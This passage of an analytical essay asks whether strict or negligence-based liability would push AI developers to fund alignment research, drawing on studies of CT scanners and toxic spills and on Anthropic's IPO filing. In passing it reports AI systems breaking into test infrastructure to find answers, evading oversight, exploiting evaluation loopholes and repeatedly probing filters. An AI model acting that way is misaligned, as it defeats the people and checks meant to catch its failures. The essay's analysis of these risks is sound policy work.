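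Some of the scanner makers' safety inventions added alerts and better dose controls to existing machines. Others revived a long-neglected method of computing the image, which allowed much lower doses but made scans slower and less sharp. The alerts resemble an AI developer's output filters, while the revived method is closer to alignment work because it changed how the machine did its main job. Public pressure therefore led to more than the cheapest fixes. But the engineers already knew a method that would work, and alignment researchers do not.

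The study's main limitation is that liability law did not change. The pressure came from hospitals, which ordered fewer high-radiation scans and became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. The people at risk were the hospitals' own patients. A company has less reason to pay extra for an AI agent that is safer for strangers, so its developer would feel less pressure from customers. The study shows that an industry can redirect its research within a few years when customers want safer products, but not that the prospect of paying damages would have the same effect.

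### Toxic spills under strict liability and negligence

American laws on toxic waste allow a more direct comparison of strict liability with negligence. Under the federal Superfund law, companies that contributed to the most contaminated sites must pay for the clean-up even if they were careful. Most states have similar laws for less contaminated sites, but not all of these are strict. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995, and the others relied on negligence.

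In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) counted spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and industrial solvents in every state over those years. After allowing for the amount of industry, they found that strict-liability states generally had 30% to 70% more spills than other states. When they also allowed for the types of industry in each state, the difference disappeared for solvents but remained for ammonia and chlorine.

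It would be surprising if strict liability made firms more careless. Strict-liability states may be better at reporting spills, or states with the worst spills may have passed the strictest laws. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) examined the second possibility, this time counting the people injured in spills.

| What the comparison allows for | Injuries in strict-liability states, compared with negligence states |
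|---|---|
| Industry, population and politics | More than twice as many |
| Lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Each state's reasons for choosing its liability rule | About half as many |

States with more past spills and injuries were much more likely to have strict liability. When Alberini and Austin adjusted for this, strict liability was associated with fewer injuries instead of more. Within the strict-liability states, injuries declined slowly, by about 10% over five years. *Accidents waiting to happen* (2002), the final version of their study, concludes that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of spills.

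This is the most relevant result for the choice between danger-based liability and negligence, but it depends heavily on the statistical method. The 1999 version uses past spills to predict which states would choose strict liability. This works only if past spills affect later injuries solely through the choice of law, which is doubtful because a leaky plant may keep leaking under either law. Alberini and Austin's first calculation of the margin of error also failed, so they had to use a less suitable one. Because the federal law applied in every state, the study measures only what a strict state law added to it.

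American juries matter less in the studies of pollution liability than in those of product liability, because a polluter's main cost is cleaning up the site. A state agency usually finds the polluter and brings the claim. Victims of an AI agent would have to find the developer and bring the claim themselves, so the same rule would probably put less pressure on a developer than it did on a chemical plant.

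Other parts of the state laws also seem to have mattered. In strict-liability states, rules that made polluters compensate victims, and rules that allowed punitive damages against uncooperative firms, were associated with 20% to 26% fewer acid spills. A civil-law country could easily adopt the compensation rules, but would have to replace punitive damages with a fine.

Researchers measuring the effect of AI liability will have the same trouble separating cause from effect. Legislatures often act after accidents, so the countries with the strictest AI laws may at first also have the most reported incidents.

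### Dangerous work in small firms

In 1973, Allied Chemical transferred production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished product. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and pesticide dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. The federal environmental agency fined Life Sciences $3.8m, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

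Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, investigated whether such arrangements were common. They studied work that exposes people to substances that can make them ill many years later. A large company can hand this work to a small one, which may have closed by the time the workers fall ill. They examined how many small companies entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, while liability for such illnesses was changing, and linked the legal changes to substantial changes in how many entered risky industries.

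The weakness is that new firms can enter an industry for many reasons. Stricter liability can attract newcomers through ordinary competition, even if they can pay for the harm they cause. Congress also introduced national workplace safety rules in 1970, so liability was not the only change.

In the toxic waste studies, Alberini and Austin found that in strict-liability states, 1% more small factories was associated with 1.2% more injuries from spills, while the number of large factories had no clear association with injuries. In negligence states, 1% more large factories was associated with 1.7% more injuries. This difference suggests that strict liability either moved risky work to small firms or made large firms more careful than small ones. Small factories may find it harder to operate safely, but that would be true under both rules.

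Strict liability did not obviously create more small firms. Their share of all factories rose only from 67% to 70% between 1987 and 1995, although 13 more states had strict liability by the end. Large companies may have passed work to small firms that already existed. The studies lack data on assets, so they define a small factory as one with fewer than 20 employees. Such a factory can belong to a rich company, so the evidence that companies evaded liability is indirect.

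An AI developer would find it hard to move the training of a leading model to a tiny company, because training needs enormous computing power. But it could easily license the model to a company with few assets, which would then run the riskiest agents. A danger-based statute that made only the operator liable would encourage this arrangement. The revised Directive makes it less attractive, because the developer of a defective model remains liable too. Most harm from AI agents also appears much sooner than cancer from a chemical, which gives a small operator less time to close down before victims sue.

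### Conditions for research and for withdrawal

Implant suppliers and scanner makers serving American medicine both came under sudden pressure after patients suffered harm. The suppliers left the market, while the scanner makers developed safer machines, probably mainly because the scanner makers could do more about the danger.

Suppose an AI developer earns €5m a year from hospitals, before safety spending and damages, and expects to pay €9m in damages for their use of its model. If €2m of additional training would reduce the damages to €1m, the developer does the training and makes a €2m profit. If the same training would reduce the damages only to €6m, the developer would still lose €3m, so it stops selling to hospitals. The liability rule and the initial danger are the same in both cases, so the result depends, as in Tsoy's model, on how much of the harm research can prevent.

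The theoretical model in Galasso and Luo's radiation study leads to a similar conclusion. Pressure for safety increases research overall if products are much less safe than science allows. If they are already close to that limit, the pressure mainly discourages work on riskier products. The model assumes that firms know how safe science allows products to be, but nobody knows this for alignment, and finding out is a large part of the research.

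How easily a company can leave a market also matters. The polymer suppliers gave up a small market and kept the rest of their business, but a scanner maker could not give up scanners. An AI developer might stop selling to hospitals or banks, but it would be much less likely to give up agents altogether if it expects most of its future income to come from them. Liability for all agents is therefore more likely to lead to research than liability in one small field, which a developer can leave without losing much income.

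Unpredictable claims make companies more likely to withdraw products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that liability especially burdens new products with uncertain risks, and so can block inventions that would reduce accidents. An AI developer might likewise keep an older model with known faults instead of introducing a safer one that fails in unfamiliar ways. European law reduces this problem somewhat, because judges rather than juries usually set damages and punitive awards are rare. Civil-law liability should therefore cause fewer withdrawals than American liability did. But the same features also reduce the damages developers expect to pay, which weakens their incentive to do research.

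### Missing evidence from civil-law countries

There is very little evidence of this kind from civil-law countries. Galasso and Luo wrote in their implant study that they knew of only two earlier empirical studies in economics and management that linked liability to innovation, and both used American data. The effects of the 1985 product liability directive and Germany's Environmental Liability Act on accidents and research remain largely unmeasured.

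One reason is that European reforms are harder to study. The German act took effect throughout the country on 1 January 1991, so no German state kept the old rule and could serve as a comparison. Germany had reunified three months earlier, and much of East German industry was closing, so pollution would have fallen with or without the act.

Member states implemented the 1985 directive at different times, with France waiting until 1998. The French delay doesn't support a comparison like the American one, because French courts had already made professional sellers liable for dangerous defects on strict terms. Finland and Luxembourg, which had no development-risk defence, are too small for a useful comparison.

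The revised Directive may offer a better opportunity for research, since Austria and some other states are late in implementing it. Researchers could compare how many people in Austria and Germany claim compensation for defective software, and how much they receive. This comparison would not measure the effect on alignment, because a developer that sells a model in both countries does not train it separately for each.

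## Whether the money goes to alignment

A developer that expects to pay heavily for harm will look for the cheapest way to reduce those payments. It can train its models to behave better, but it can also restrict them, keep them out of Europe or make claims harder to win. The table roughly rates each response.

| Response | Cost | Time before it works | Effect on claims | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
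| Filters and monitoring | Moderate, with extra computing for every use | Weeks | Fewer, except for failures they miss | Lower |
| Narrower permissions | Small, but the agent can do less | Days | Reliably fewer | Lower |
| Contract terms | Small | As soon as customers sign | Fewer from customers, none fewer from strangers | Mostly unchanged |
| Delayed or withheld EU release | Lost European revenue | At once | Very few from Europe | Lower in Europe |
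| Lawyers and secrecy | High for each dispute | During the dispute | Fewer successful ones | Unchanged or higher |
| Alignment research | High | Months or years | Uncertain, but possibly far fewer for years | Lower everywhere |

Narrower permissions are the surest way to prevent a particular accident. For example, an agent that must ask before each payment can't empty an account overnight. But customers pay for agents that work on their own. Anthropic's agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days at a time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. If a developer earns €20m a year from an agent and a new restriction drives away a tenth of its customers, the developer loses €2m a year, as much as the alignment work costs in the €100m example.

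Contract terms are an inexpensive but unreliable way to limit liability. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for what its agents do for them, according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses terms of service. Such terms cannot bind people who never agreed to them or override the revised Directive. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic has told investors the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when agents cause harm.

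Warnings may not protect developers much either. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so the ruling does not settle how much a warning protects a developer in a product liability case.

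Keeping a model out of the EU prevents most European claims, but is rarely worthwhile for a profitable product. A developer that earns €50m in Europe and expects €10m in damages there would lose far more than it saved. A worldwide delay is more useful for alignment, because the developer can spend the time correcting the model. If it delayed only the European release, users elsewhere would find the faults first. Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)).

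In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as a sign of poor safeguards. Such records help companies defend themselves mainly against negligence claims, so a change to danger-based liability would remove the incentive to look careful while companies would still benefit from preventing harm.

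Developers can still benefit from secrecy under either rule. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect AI companies to face countless court fights, with "a historic paper trail to tap". A developer that fears this may tell its researchers to write less down, which would harm alignment as much as missing logs do. Governments can limit secrecy directly. Kahn reports that in October 2026 the White House ordered frontier developers to immediately disclose any known incidents involving rogue AI.

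### Failures that filters miss

Filters are the most serious competitor to alignment, because they prevent real harm, work quickly and produce results that a developer can count. Suppose the developer in the €100m example pays for all the harm it causes. For €1m it can buy a filter that stops half of the expected €10m of harm, so it buys the filter first. It then has to decide whether to spend €2m on alignment, which would have prevented €4m of harm without the filter. The answer depends on which failures alignment prevents:

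- If the filter already stops all of them, alignment saves nothing more.
- If the filter stops half of them, alignment saves €2m and only covers its cost.
- If the filter misses all of them, alignment saves the full €4m.

The case for alignment is therefore strongest where a model's harmful actions look like its ordinary work. Porcaro reports that in a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, one model tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task. The forbidden commands in such a test look much like the permitted ones, so a filter can't easily separate them.

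Filters also work less well against persistent agents. If a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts, an agent that tries once has a 1% chance of getting through. If the agent keeps trying other ways, and each attempt has the same chance, its chance of getting through at least once is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. Training the agent to stop when it meets a restriction prevents the repeated attempts.

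Better monitoring can also prevent some of this harm. A monitor that shuts the agent down after three blocked attempts would leave it about a 3% chance of getting through, but only if the monitor notices the attempts. Anthropic warns in its share-offering documents that models are getting better at circumventing oversight and that agents may work too fast for human reviewers to follow (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If that continues, each euro spent on monitoring will prevent less harm as agents become more autonomous, and alignment will become the better investment.

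The choice of liability rule matters most for the harm that remains after all the usual precautions. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. Only strict liability reliably makes developers pay for the remaining harm, which gives them a reason to look for ways to prevent it that no court could yet have required.

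### Slow results and shared benefits

The calculation above assumed that alignment work succeeds. If the €2m project has only a 40% chance of success, its expected saving falls from €4m to €1.6m, and a developer that cares only about money will not pay for it. If the same method would also work on next year's model, the expected saving rises to €3.2m and the project is worthwhile, but researchers cannot always know whether a method will work on the next model.

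Developers also have difficulty telling whether alignment work has succeeded. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer may pay for research, see good test results and still face the same liability claims after release. Filters have this problem too, but a developer can at least see what they block in real use.

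Rivals may benefit from the research without paying for it, by reading published papers or hiring the people who did the work. Copying does not reduce the damages that the original developer avoids, but it removes the advantage of selling the safest model and gives every developer a reason to wait. Suppose a €2m project would save a developer €4m in damages each year. If a rival is going to publish the same method in six months, starting now saves only €2m more than waiting, which is what the project costs. If every developer expects the others to go first, the work may not get done.

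Reputation partly counteracts this problem. Anthropic has told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model, even one it did not develop, could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A developer that believes this has a reason to share safety research with its competitors that liability alone does not provide, because a competitor's accident does not increase the damages the developer owes.

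Liability also steers research towards harms that victims can trace and courts will compensate. Suppose a developer can afford one of two €2m projects. The first reduces everyday errors and prevents €4m of expected harm. The developer would have to pay for 60% of that harm, so the project saves it €2.4m. The second reduces the risk of the developer losing control of an agent and prevents €20m of expected harm. That harm would come from a disaster that bankrupts the developer after it has paid 5% of the losses, so the project saves it only €1m. The developer chooses the first project, although the second would prevent five times as much harm.

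Strict liability would move spending toward ordinary chatbot errors, which some critics would welcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on these everyday errors (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

However, the two kinds of harm can have the same cause. An agent that works around restrictions might delete a customer's files this year and break into a power company next year. Liability for the files would give the developer a reason to fund research that also makes the larger accident less likely. The larger risk falls only if the developer corrects the underlying cause instead of filtering out the small accidents.

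### Effects on competition

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot filter what the model does on someone else's server, narrow its permissions or cut off a dangerous customer. Only the safeguards trained into the model go with it, and users can remove some of those. Strict liability would push the company either to invest in alignment that is hard to undo or to stop publishing. If free downloads earn it little, it will probably stop, so Kahn's concern about open-source AI is reasonable.

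Lawmakers could address this concern by copying the revised Directive's exemption for non-commercial software, although some victims would then have no claim. Without any exemption, alignment research could also suffer, because independent researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. But Sam Altman has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models, though his company mainly sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones disappeared.

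Because alignment research is mostly a fixed cost, large developers can afford it more easily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131bn on hand. A €10m project would take less than 0.01% of that, but a third of the assets of the €30m start-up in the earlier examples.

Insolvency, by contrast, favours the start-up, because it can never lose more than €30m. Strict liability could therefore favour small companies in the market for dangerous uses and large ones everywhere else. Legislators could limit strict liability to the largest developers, using revenue and spending thresholds like those Anthropic has proposed for new testing and reporting duties. The victims of smaller developers would then have to rely on the ordinary liability rules.

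Kahn warns that developers might start to run accounting or legal services themselves. This would give them a stronger incentive for alignment but reduce the pressure from customers. Independent accounting firms can compare several models and drop one that makes too many mistakes, whereas a developer that runs its own accounting service will normally use its own model. Pressure from damages would replace pressure from business customers, which would leave the public worse off if few victims sue.

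**Developers outside the EU.** A foreign developer that sells in Europe faces the same rules as a European one, although a victim may struggle to collect from a company with no assets there. Competition elsewhere is a harder problem, because a developer that slows down to make its European product safer may lose American and Asian customers to companies that do not sell in Europe.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)). Doubling this share would leave 88% for everything else instead of 94%. If other progress slowed in proportion, Anthropic would fall behind by roughly three weeks a year. That is a modest delay in exchange for much safer models, but a developer in a close race may still refuse to accept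 it.

The disadvantage would shrink if other countries adopted similar rules. American senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that developers, or the users who instruct the agents, would be liable, according to Free Press Journal.

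### What Anthropic has told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose their risks. Anthropic's October 2026 filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, Ortutay reports. An earlier version of the filing described possible claims from customers and users over rogue agents. Anthropic named misalignment among the reasons more autonomous agents could do more harm (Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026)). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes.

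These warnings show that Anthropic's management and lawyers connect misaligned agents with legal claims, but not that the company spends more on alignment as a result. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to list everything. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talk of existential risk used to help Anthropic stand out from its competitors, but that the company can be held liable for what it writes in a prospectus.

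Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote very little about the risks to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of disclosure rules, and liability can turn harm to others into a risk to investors. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, investors are at risk only if someone can make the company pay or customers leave.

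The 6% estimate is the closest thing to a public figure for Anthropic's safety spending, but it provides little evidence about the effect of liability. It covers only one week and includes safety work other than alignment. Anthropic published it as a possible way to gauge the pace of AI development and did not link it to legal risk. Researchers could learn more by comparing the share before and after the revised Directive takes effect, although new models and regulations will also affect it.

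Anthropic also has its own reasons to invest in safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets shareholders enforce this duty but does not let injured strangers do so. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company for years, thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

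### Regulation, customers and reputation

The AI Act can require a developer to test for a danger before it harms anyone. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases safety investment whether it applies to the AI provider or to the firms that use its model, although a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Regulation is therefore better suited than liability to disasters whose damage no developer could pay for. Anthropic's proposed duties likewise concentrate on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. Liability is more useful for dangers that regulators have not thought of, and for encouraging research beyond what the rules require.

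Customers can put much more financial pressure on an AI company than most courts can. Anthropic had $16.3bn in revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Losing 1% of its sales for six months would therefore cost it $163m, more than the entire harm in the €100m example. It depends on a few large customers for much of its revenue, and it presents itself to businesses as the safety-minded choice, according to Ortutay. This gives it a strong reason to stop agents from damaging its customers' systems.

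But customers also want more capable agents, and will often accept some risk to get them. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure is one reason developers push ahead despite believing AI could cause human extinction (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, but reputation can protect strangers if journalists or regulators find out what happened. It also covers harms that courts do not compensate, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the public and political backlash after a major AI incident. The report named no sources. The executives seem to take that threat seriously, but a company can spend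 money planning for a backlash without making its models safer.

Liability adds most to a developer's incentives when its customers are satisfied and harm to others gets little attention. Someone who loses files because of another person's AI agent has no contract to cancel and is unlikely to make the news, so a claim for damages may be the only way to make the developer bear any of the loss. Under the revised Directive, such a claim is often worth little or nothing.
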